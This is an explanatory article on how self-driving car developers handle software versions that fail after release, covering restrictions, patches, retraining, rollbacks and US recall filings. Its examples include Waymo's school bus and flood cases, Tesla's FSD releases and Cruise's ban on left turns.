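# How self-driving developers fix a software version that fails after deployment: restrictions, code patches and retraining

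## The driving software, its releases and the three ways to respond to a failure

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi owned by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo traced the mistake to a software release that had reached most of its cars only that month, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

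Developers regularly release new versions of the software that runs self-driving cars. Each version is tested before release, but it can still fail once thousands of cars use it every day, in places and conditions that the tests did not cover. Developers can then respond in three ways. They can restrict where, when or how the cars drive while they work on the problem. They can patch the code, which means making a small, targeted change. Or they can retrain the neural networks, the parts of the software that learn their behaviour from data, on data that now includes the failure. A restriction tends to come first and retraining last, though no published standard seems to prescribe that order.

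People call two different kinds of product "self-driving". An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's taxis, is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, without a human driver. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name.

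### Modules and end-to-end networks

Engineers use "the stack" to mean all the driving software, from sensor processing to steering commands. The traditional stack is modular, meaning that it is a chain of components that each do one job and produce outputs a person can read. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, such as a stationary school bus 30 metres ahead with its red lights flashing. Prediction estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A detailed map supplies lanes, signs and traffic lights before the sensors pick them up. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as one more input, a sort of memory that helps most in poor visibility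 and on complicated roads.

Perception is usually learned, because nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Prediction is now often learned too. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, present a 2023 prediction network that works much like a large language model, with small movements in place of words and whole trajectories in place of sentences. Planning long relied on heuristics, which are driving rules that a programmer writes by hand, such as how long to wait behind a double-parked car before going round it. In 2017 most stacks were huge hand-written C++ code bases of this kind, as the hosts recall in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with the head of the British developer Wayve. Control is still mostly conventional engineering.

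The modules are much less separate on the road than on a diagram. In the school bus case, Waymo had changed its prediction method, and the error appeared in the car's decision to move.

Waymo once used many specialised models, including one to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. It now considers that arrangement unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its replacement, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles slower reasoning about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories for the car. The full model is too big for a car's computer,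 so Waymo uses it to train smaller models that run on board.

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or controls, with no hand-written planner in between. Tesla is the best-known developer of one. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's driving software, wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the signals used to correct a network during training. When the network steers differently from the human driver in the training data, training adjusts every layer, including those that process the camera pixels. Elluswamy argues for this design because driving is full of small value judgements, such as whether to go round a puddle or briefly use the empty oncoming lane, that are hard to code by hand but that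 a network can learn from human drivers.

Details of particular Tesla versions are harder to find. According to a personal web page, *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) / Autopilot*, the first end-to-end version, v12, arrived in November 2023 and replaced some 300,000 lines of C++, and v14 arrived in October 2025 with a network ten times larger. By August 2026 the latest version was v14.3.7. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reported a driver's account of that version failing to stop at an active railway crossing.

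Waymo's design is closer to Tesla's than their public dispute suggests, since Waymo also lets correction signals run through its whole model during training. But Waymo's model keeps readable intermediate outputs (objects, their attributes and the road layout), and a separate onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as partly AI. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems, and cautions that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants would also protect Waymo's head start.

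How a developer can fix a failure depends on whether an engineer can find the part of the software to change. If a car mishandles railway crossings because of a heuristic, a programmer can edit the heuristic's code. An end-to-end network has no specific line of code for railway crossings, so its developer can retrain it, add a separate check around it, or keep the cars away from crossings.

### Who owns the cars

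Waymo owns its fleet, which makes the last of those options easy. It can hold cars in the depot, shrink the service area or load a different version without asking anyone. Tesla sells its cars, so it has to send changes over the air to customers' cars.

A software update can still reach almost every car quickly. In April 2026 Tesla found that version 2026.8.6 of its car software, which was not driving software, could delay the rear-view camera image. *Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced* reports that Tesla began sending the correction on 11 April and that 99.92% of the cars had it before the recall became public. Letters to owners were not due until 3 July. The fault affected 218,868 cars, according to News Ghana's *Tesla Recalls 218,000 Vehicles Over Rearview Camera Delay*, so about 175 were still uncorrected. Updating those last cars depends on their owners. When Tesla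 corrected the airbag settings of some 131,000 Model 3 cars the same way, owners had to check for themselves that the new version was on the car, according to *Проблем с въздушните възглавници на Tesla Model 3* in the Bulgarian publication 24 Chasa.

The age of the cars is another obstacle. Customers keep cars for years, and the camera fault affected only cars with a computer that Tesla stopped making in January 2024. If the personal page on FSD is right that v13 went only to cars with the newer computer, a correction that exists only in the newest network may never reach older cars.

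### One version, from code freeze to daily service

A release starts with a code freeze, when developers stop adding changes so that they ship the same version they test. They then test that version in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads, which *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists as the company's basic types of testing.

The cheaper form of simulation replays recorded drives, but the recorded traffic does not react if the new version brakes where the old one did not. In closed-loop simulation, which is more expensive, the other vehicles respond to what the car does. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model for this purpose, the Waymo World Model, which can start from a real event and generate camera and lidar images of what happens next. On closed courses, engineers can stage dangerous situations with real cars. In tests on public roads, a trained operator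 has traditionally sat behind the wheel, ready to take over.

People then hold a readiness review to decide whether the results justify a release, and for which operating domain. The operating domain is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which a system is approved to drive (the industry term is operational design domain, or ODD). An ADS may be approved for city streets but not freeways, or for rain but not snow.

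The developer can change the operating domain without changing the code that drives the car. After an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026, Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to remove conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads from its approved scope, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not improve how they drove through it. A temporary limit like this, used while engineers develop a fix, is called an interim guardrail.

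Once the review approves a version, the developer installs it on part of the fleet and then, if nothing alarming happens, on more of it. This can take weeks. Waymo's release of 7 November 2024 reached the last car on 26 December, seven weeks later.

After approval comes a monitoring stage. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says this stage is meant to check whether the cars in service meet the metrics on which the approval was based. Waymo now runs an automated evaluator, the Critic, over its driving logs to flag poor behaviour, and also uses reports from riders and local communities. Engineers turn flagged events into examples of what the car should have done, retrain on them, test the result in simulation and put it through the safety review again. Waymo describes this as the normal way a failure on the road improves a later version.

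When a failure must be fixed before a later version is due, a developer can ship a hotfix, a patch released ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo chose a hotfix for the school bus problem.

### What a recall is, and why it may come last

In US law, a recall is a procedure for handling safety defects. A software recall may involve only an update and a filing, without cars returning to a workshop. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), Part 573 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a manufacturer five working days to report a defect once the manufacturer or the regulator determines that it affects safety. The report must describe the defect, the remedy the manufacturer will apply and the events that led to the determination.

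The five days are counted from the determination, not from the first failure or the repair. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall over freeway construction zones on 8 June 2026, and NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the company's report 12 June. By 8 June, the cars had already been off the freeways for almost three weeks.

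A company can therefore fix its software before it decides on a recall. Waymo finished updating its cars for the school bus problem on 17 November 2025 and decided on the recall on 2 December. The gap was longer in an earlier case, in which Waymo cars had been hitting barriers such as chains and gates across driveways. A software release on 7 November 2024 made these collisions much rarer, and the whole fleet had it by the end of December. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four months later, on 1 May 2025. The company said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it did so to meet reporting obligations.

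A company can also file a recall before it has a final fix. Waymo filed the flood recall with only an interim remedy in place, the restriction of 20 April, and NHTSA replied that it would need an amended report describing the final remedy. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls. It had finished the update for the first, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, on 6 November, but was still working on a remedy for the second, which concerned closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

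So the date of a recall is a poor guide to how fast a company reacted. The chronology in the recall filing is a better guide, although the company writes it.

### The three responses side by side

The times below come from those chronologies where they exist. The freeway dates are from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Response | What it changes | Time to deploy | What it can reach | What it costs |
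|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The operating domain; the driving code stays as it is | Same day for flooded roads, in the report to NHTSA; one day after the failures of 18 May 2026 on freeways, in the report to NHTSA | Any failure that the developer can tie to a place, a time, a speed or weather | Lost service for as long as it lasts; the faulty behaviour remains |
| Patch | A few rules or settings in the code | 18 days from the decision to the last car for the school bus hotfix, in the report to NHTSA; about eight weeks from the first known event | Failures with a cause that engineers can locate and put into a rule | Engineering and testing time; one more rule that may clash with others |
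| Retraining | The learned behaviour of one or more networks | Estimate: from several weeks to about a year; no filing gives a time for retraining alone | Failures of recognition or judgement that no short rule captures | Data, computing and a broad new round of tests, since behaviour can change in places nobody meant to touch |

The patch and retraining rows are uncertain because Waymo does not disclose in its filings whether a given update changed hand-written code, a network or both. The school bus hotfix is in the patch row because Waymo says the software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped, which sounds like a changed priority in a planner. The freeway remedy is harder to classify because it improved the recognition of construction zones, which usually means work on a network, but also changed how the software ranks one hazard against another. The first cars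 received it four weeks after the restriction of 19 May, and the last cars after six weeks. If part of the remedy was retraining, then retraining can be quick when it concerns one narrow skill.

One of the slower fixes, for chains and gates, took more than seven months. Work was already under way in May 2024, and the finished release didn't reach every car until late December. Tesla's major FSD versions, each a new generation of the network, arrived eleven to twelve months apart, according to the dates on the personal page (November 2023, November 2024, October 2025). Smaller releases in between may well have carried retrained parts, so correcting any single failure probably takes less than a year.

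## Why a version that passed its tests fails elsewhere

A version that passed its tests can fail in service for three reasons. The first is what engineers call a regression, where the new version has lost an ability that the previous one had. The second is an old gap, a weakness that earlier versions also had but that shows only when the fleet enters new places, roads or weather. The third is a change in the world, such as a city rebuilding a junction after the developer has mapped it.

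Which fixes will work depends on the cause of the failure. A developer can fix a regression by reinstalling the previous version, as Tesla did when FSD Beta 10.3 went wrong within a day of its release in October 2021. Reinstalling doesn't help with an old gap, because the previous version has it too. If the failure comes from a change in the world, a corrected map may be enough, without new driving software.

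### Telling the causes apart

Engineers get the best evidence by loading the recording of the failure into a simulator and letting the previous version drive. If the previous version handles the scene, the failure is a regression. Waymo said its school bus failure was a regression. If both versions fail, either the weakness is older than the release or the driving environment has changed.

A single replay can mislead engineers, because a version that fails in 30% of attempts still passes even three replays in a row about a third of the time. Engineers therefore need many runs with small variations in speed and timing. They also need closed-loop simulation once the two versions start to drive differently.

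Engineers can check earlier drives through the same place to tell whether a failure comes from a weakness the software already had or from a change in the world. If cars with the same software passed a junction without trouble in March and fail there in June, the junction has probably changed. Engineers can also edit the simulated scene, for example by restoring the old lane markings, and see whether the failure goes away.

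The date when failures begin is another clue to their cause. A regression appears car by car as each one receives the new version. A staged release allows a fair comparison because old and new versions drive the same streets during the same period. Failures from a gap that earlier versions also had tend to start when the service expands or the season changes. If failures start at one spot, on every version, without a release or expansion, the road itself is probably the cause. Outsiders can rarely check any of this because the developer keeps the recordings and the old versions.

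### How testing misses a hazard

A careful test programme can miss an old gap in the software because the hazard that exposes it is rare. As an invented example, suppose a hazard turns up on average once per 500,000 miles in the test region, and the developer drives 200,000 test miles there. The expected number of encounters is 200,000 / 500,000 = 0.4. If encounters are independent and equally likely on every mile, the probability that the developer finishes its test drives without meeting the hazard is e^-0.4, or about 67%.

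Now the developer opens service in another region, where the same hazard occurs once per 20,000 miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day there meets it five times a day on average. The chance of no encounter on the first day is e^-5, or less than 1%.

More test miles help slowly, and it matters a great deal where the test cars drive them. To have a 95% chance of meeting the hazard at least once, the developer would need about 1.5 million miles in the test region but only 60,000 in the new region.

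The software may also meet a hazard in testing and handle it correctly. If it mishandles one encounter in ten, there is a 96% chance of no failure in the 200,000 test miles, while the fleet in the new region will fail every other day on average.

Real hazards are often less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Floods come with storms, so a region may have none for months and then fifty flooded streets in one evening. Tests run only in a dry season won't show how the software handles floods, whatever the yearly average is. Simulation can fill this gap, but only for hazards that somebody thought to include.

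### What happens when a driving model changes city

In the example, the hazard is new to the software. Research on driving models suggests that a model can get worse even at ordinary driving when it is used in a new place.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model to imitate human drivers in Boston, then tested it on simulated roads in Singapore, where people drive on the left. They used 4,000 nine-second traffic scenes per city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. The Boston model reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore scenes, left the road in 36%, was in a collision in about 4%, and ran out of time in 20%.

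Even a model trained on Singapore drivers reached its goal in only 55% of the same scenes, because the training set was small and learning by imitation needs a lot of data. The change of city therefore explains about 13 percentage points of the failures, and the rest would have happened without it.

In one Boston scene, a car controlled by the Singapore-trained model kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. The simulator gave the model the position of every nearby road and vehicle directly, so better cameras would not have prevented the crash. *Fail2Drive* (2026) also suggests that better sensing is not enough, although it varies driving conditions in a simulator and not the city. Under unfamiliar conditions, the performance of seven learned models fell by an average of 16.3%, while that of a planner with privileged access to the simulator's own information about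 the scene fell by 25%.

Wang and colleagues then trained copies of the Boston model against each other on Singapore's map, without recordings of Singapore drivers. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. The same kind of training on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so the model seems to have needed training on the local road layout in particular.

In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) compared the paths that camera-based networks planned for the next three seconds with the paths that human drivers took. SparseDrive, an end-to-end research model trained on Boston data, was off by 0.90 metres on average in Singapore. After further training on Singapore data, its error fell to 0.54 metres. The error of a second model, VAD, fell only from 1.25 to 1.19 metres, though the rate of collisions in its planned paths fell by more than a third.

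The amount of local data a model needs seems to depend on which city it was trained in and which city it is moved to. A random 5% of the Boston data reduced the Singapore-trained SparseDrive's error from 1.01 to 0.77 metres, while 5% of the Singapore data reduced the Boston-trained version's error only from 0.90 to 0.89 metres.

Averages for a whole city can also hide poor performance in one district. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a test of SparseDrive, again trained only in Boston, in three parts of Singapore. The planned path would have led to a collision in 0.01% of cases in Boston, 0.10% in the Queenstown district and 0.51% in Holland Village. All of these path comparisons miss how a small error can grow into a large one, because nobody drives the planned path.

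#### Good scores at home may partly be memory

A model can also do well in its test region because it has memorized the place. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test areas did not overlap, retrained several models, and compared the old and new models on scenes absent from both training sets.

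The three models with cameras or lidar lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points out of 100 when tested in places absent from their training data. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5. Most of the loss came from scenes where the model failed completely, often because the car's planned path left the road. For one model, the share of complete failures rose from 5.4% to 10.6% of scenes.

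In places where no training drive had passed, the models trained on the original data did hardly any better than the retrained ones. This is the comparison that best supports the idea that the original models had memorized places. Some of the original models even drew stretches of road that no camera could see, because training drives had been there.

Another study conflicts with this finding. Löwens and colleagues, whose work Poh and colleagues discuss, removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop there for one of the same models. Their benchmark consists partly of artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on real recordings with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. They did not test whether the drop also occurs in re-rendered scenes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

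If the models do memorize places, they may also perform worse when those places change. A memorized road layout helps only until the road is rebuilt. Poh and colleagues did not test rebuilt roads, so this is only a plausible consequence of their result.

#### Evidence that models can transfer

Driving models don't always get worse in a new country. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a model trained entirely in simulation, without recordings of human driving. A version trained only on maps of US cities, where traffic drives on the right, scored 0.747 for realistic driving in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The model had apparently learned to follow whatever lanes it was given rather than to keep right. Realism is a less demanding test than reaching the goal, but the result is evidence against the claim that a learned model must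 fail in a new country.

A lack of variety in the training data may be part of the explanation. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, Jaiswal (2026) found that a model trained on 63,000 scenes from two datasets predicted what came next in scenes from Miami and Austin more accurately than one trained on 200,000 scenes from a single dataset. Jaiswal did not test how well the models would drive.

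Commercial systems train on far more data than any of these research models, so their performance probably doesn't drop by the same amounts, though it may still drop. Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's 500-city tour as evidence that large models can drive in unfamiliar cities that resemble those in their training data. They think developers still need to collect local driving data for cities with very different traffic.

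### Tesla's FSD in China and Europe

Tesla has tried both approaches, with little local data in China and much more in Europe.

Tesla released assisted driving on city streets to customers in China in late February 2025. A month earlier, Musk had told investors that China did not let Tesla take training video out of the country, while the US government did not let it train its networks in China. Tesla was therefore using street videos from the internet, along with simulation, to teach the software Chinese signs and rules. He named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties, because cars may use them only at certain hours.

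Owners who filmed their first drives soon reported traffic fines and cars straying into bus and bicycle lanes. These individual accounts can't establish a failure rate, but they fit the description of an old gap, since the software had had little chance to learn Chinese lane rules. More than a year later, Tesla still had only partial permission in China. Its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said on the April 2026 earnings call that broader approval was "still not there" and that he hoped for it by the third quarter (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*).

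Europe was slower because the EU requires an authority to approve a system before customers can use it, whereas in the United States a manufacturer certifies its own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards. Tesla applied to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, for approval of FSD Supervised. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs by the RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres that FSD had driven in Europe. The RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026, as The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported.

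Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said on the April call that the European version had the same architecture and training procedure as the American one, "except it had more Europe data". RDW says the two versions are not comparable. Both statements can be true, because the same training procedure produces a different network when the data changes. For the same reason, FSD's American record is weak evidence of how the European version will drive.

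By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven some 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents", according to the RDW. The RDW's explanation doesn't define a relevant incident. Every car also had a driver who could correct mistakes before they became incidents, so the figure reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver.

Drivers could set Tesla's FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which meant 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The feature worked as Tesla had designed it, and the RDW had approved it, but other countries objected. Sweden asked Tesla in June to remove the option, and Belgian road-safety groups complained about the system's behaviour in 30 km/h zones, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* (2026). Germany made a lower cap a condition of its support.

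On 3 November the RDW announced that it had approved a new maximum of 10%, and that the setting would return to zero each time the driver starts the car. Tesla also renamed the system in Europe from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the RDW regards these as minor changes and found no unwanted effect on how the car drives. So Tesla dealt with the local rule that caused the most friction by changing a setting, but relied on European data for the driving itself. According to *Q&A* (2026) by ETSC, a road-safety campaign group, EU-wide approval was still pending at the start of December, and a vote was possible on the 15th.

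Musk has since accepted that even American cities need separate checks before Tesla removes the supervising driver. Asked in April 2026 when customers' cars would drive unsupervised, he guessed the fourth quarter, and said Tesla would release the feature gradually "as we feel like a particular geography is confirmed to be safe". He gave complex intersections, bad road markings and difficult weather as reasons. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) called this a significant walk-back, and argued that companies like Waymo had planned for such problems from the start. The criticism of Musk's timetable is fair, but checking each area separately is sensible, because if a hazard can be 25 times as common in one region as in another, a good record in Austin does not show that the software is safe in Boston.

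### How failures come to light

To confirm that a place is safe, developers need to notice when their cars fail there. They have several ways to detect these failures, but each misses some.

An event trigger makes the car's software save a recording when something unusual happens, such as hard braking, a collision or a driver taking over. Developers also use triggers to collect training data. Triggers catch sudden events well but can miss mistakes that don't involve one. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus without braking may not activate any trigger. An automated evaluator such as Waymo's Critic should catch some of these cases if it checks for the rule the car broke.

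Field monitoring means tracking rates across the whole fleet, such as collisions or interventions per million miles. Elluswamy said Tesla uses both metrics from customers' cars and its own quality-assurance fleet. This method works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. Suppose the invented fleet, again driving 100,000 miles a day, gets a new version that doubles the rate of some serious failure from one to two per million miles. Over ten days, the developer should expect two failures instead of one. But the old version would also have produced two or more in about a quarter of all ten-day periods, so two failures are only weak evidence that the new version is worse.

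A fleet-wide average can also hide a local problem. If a new city contributes 1% of the miles, its failure rate can rise tenfold while the average goes up by only 9%. Developers have to break the figures down by place, version and weather, which leaves fewer miles in each group.

Regulators see the numbers even later. The RDW has increased FSD reporting from once a year to once a month, but a bad release could still be on the road for weeks before it shows up in a report.

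Developers of driverless fleets can also look for failures in the logs of remote assistance, the staff who advise a car when it is unsure how to proceed. A cluster of requests from one street probably means that something there has changed. But the logs don't include mistakes a car made confidently, because it never asked for help. In supervised cars, developers can use the driver's interventions in a similar way. These are hard to interpret because drivers also take over out of impatience or to choose a different lane, and an inattentive driver may not react to a real mistake.

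People outside the company can notice mistakes that the software doesn't detect, because they don't rely on the perception system that made them. A rider can report that the car stopped in a dangerous place, or a police officer or firefighter that it ignored a hand signal. But riders are often looking at their phones, and some cars are empty, like the Waymo that drove into floodwater in April 2026. Witnesses also may not know whom to contact.

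Traffic citations are the narrowest channel. A citation requires an officer or camera in the right place and, for a driverless car, a law specifying who receives the ticket. Citations also miss plenty of bad driving that is legal. In a supervised car, the fine goes to the driver, so the developer may never hear of it. The Chinese bus-lane fines became widely known because owners posted their drives online.

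## Interim guardrails: rolling back, restricting and pausing

A developer that has noticed a failure can usually reduce the danger before it understands the cause. If cars drive into floodwater, keeping them away from roads that flood helps, whichever part of the software is at fault. An interim guardrail like this gives the developer time to work on a fix, and the developer means to lift it once the fix is ready.

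When a developer imposes an interim guardrail, it withdraws an approval it had already given, so not every limit on service counts as one. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). If Waymo halts service there in a snowstorm, it is keeping to its existing operating domain, because it had not finished testing for snow when it opened.

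Guardrails differ mostly in how much the developer must know about the fault to use them. A developer can bar a manoeuvre only if it knows which one goes wrong, but it can halt a whole fleet knowing almost nothing. The times in the table are estimates, except those for rollbacks, map exclusions and weather limits, which come from Tesla's and Waymo's reports of how quickly they acted.

| Guardrail | What the developer must know | How fast it acts |
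|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous version | That the previous version lacks the fault and still works with current maps and hardware | Hours, for cars that are online |
| Map exclusion | The places where the cars fail | Same day |
| Weather or time limit | The conditions that come before the failure, and a signal that announces them | Same day to set up; after that, only as fast as the signal arrives |
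| Speed cap | That the failure depends on speed | Hours to a day |
| Barred manoeuvre | Which manoeuvre goes wrong | Hours to a few days |
| More remote assistance | That cars ask for help in this situation, or that staff can spot the trouble themselves | Minutes if trained staff are on duty, otherwise weeks |
| Smaller fleet | Only that the risk has gone up | An hour or so, as cars finish their trips |
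| Full pause | Only that the risk has gone up | New trips stop at once; cars already on the road still have to get home |

A speed cap works because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 mph, but only about 16 metres from 25 mph. The cap helps when the software recognises a hazard late, but much less when it recognises the hazard in time and plans to continue anyway.

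Remote assistance runs short when many cars need it at once. If 20 people each take five minutes to handle a request, together they can handle 240 an hour. If a storm produces 300 requests in the first hour, 60 cars are still waiting at the end of it. Even if no new requests come in, the last of them waits another 15 minutes, and it may well be stopped in the middle of a junction.

### Rolling back: Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3

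In October 2021 Tesla withdrew FSD Beta 10.3, a test version of its driver assistance software for a limited group of customers, within a day of releasing it. Tesla had planned to release it on Friday 22 October, but Musk said on Saturday that the company's own testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, according to Reuters reporters Teixeira and Jin. Tesla released it late that night.

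On Sunday morning, customers began reporting false collision warnings and cars braking hard for no reason. Some drivers called the version "almost undrivable", according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. Tesla's testing had caught one regression but missed another.

Tesla acted within hours, cancelling the update on cars that had not installed it yet. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). Musk announced a temporary return to version 10.2. Some owners found they had lost the FSD beta altogether.

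By Sunday evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will. Two chips in the car's computer lost contact when the car woke from certain standby modes, such as Sentry Mode, which monitors a parked car's surroundings. The neural networks on one chip then ran irregularly, and the software calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles, apparently meaning that they were coming towards the car. Engineers wrote a correction, tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning as version 10.3.1, so the interim guardrail lasted about a day.

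Testing missed the fault because it appeared only on drives that began with the car waking from one of those standby modes. Once engineers knew this, they could fix it quickly because they had to correct a communication error rather than retrain the software's driving behaviour.

Switching off automatic emergency braking prevented false braking, which can cause the car behind to hit the Tesla, but it also left drivers without the system's help in real emergencies until they received the new version. Going back to 10.2 avoided both risks, but drivers lost any improvements made in 10.3.

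Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday 26 October, after it had begun sending out the fix. In the report it filed with NHTSA that Friday, it counted 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the corrected software. In December, Tesla amended the report, raising the count to 11,728 and stating that every car had the fix by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

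#### When there is no good version to return to

Rolling back worked for Tesla because version 10.2 didn't have the fault. It can't help when earlier versions share the fault, as in Waymo's flood recall. The recalled systems date from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026, and Waymo exempted no software version from that period. So Waymo apparently had no earlier release it could trust to stop at deep water on a faster road.

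Rolling back also gets harder the longer a fault goes unnoticed, and a developer can lose the option as its service grows. The previous version may never have passed a readiness review for a city where service began last month, or it may be unable to read the newest maps. Restoring it would bring back every bug the newer version fixed.

### Barring one manoeuvre: Cruise in 2022

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, responded to a crash by banning unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. On 3 June 2022, one of its driverless cars was making such a turn as another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

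Cruise reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) that it had disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and shrunk its service area. On 6 July it released an update with better prediction, then gradually brought the turns back. The case is evidence that such a ban can last about a month. The company didn't say when it imposed the ban, so the case doesn't show how fast a developer can impose one.

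The ban was broad given the evidence, since Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, and the police put most of the blame on the other driver. But a ban on these turns is fairly easy to work around, because a car can often make three right turns or use a junction with a green arrow. As long as the cars follow it, the ban also prevents failures on unprotected left turns without a forecast or a list of dangerous places.

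Cruise filed a recall for the 80 systems with that software only in late August, after NHTSA suggested it, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022).

### Waymo's flood restrictions

Keeping cars out of floods is much harder than stopping them from making left turns, because the developer has to predict where the water will be. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to floodwater on a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, classed it as possibly too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

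So the car had detected the hazard but made the wrong decision. In its defect report to NHTSA, Waymo said the system may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The map and weather restrictions it imposed that day did not change this behaviour. Waymo did not say how much rain or what kind of warning would close a faster road to its cars.

All 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems had the restrictions by 20 April. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, on 24 April. The regulator's reply, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates the company's report 1 May, five working days after that decision, and carries the note "Remedy Not Supplied".

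In San Antonio, Waymo went further and stopped service in late April. Service was still suspended a month later, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo evidently did not think the new restrictions were enough there.

#### Atlanta: the water came before the warning

The restrictions failed publicly on 20 May, when an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta during a storm and was stuck for about an hour, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026). Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reported that at least one other Waymo got into trouble in the same storm.

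A Waymo left its passenger, local journalist Rachael Knudsen, stranded that day. She said the car got past one pool of water and then drove into a second without slowing as much as she expected (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo told O'Kane that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo uses those alerts, among other signals, to prepare its cars for bad weather. A developer can change the settings for a whole fleet in a day, but on the day of a storm, any weather limit works only if the signal arrives before the streets flood.

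The restrictions may have had another gap. They covered faster roads, so if the car got stuck on an ordinary city street, they might not have closed that street even with a warning in force. News reports don't include the street's speed limit.

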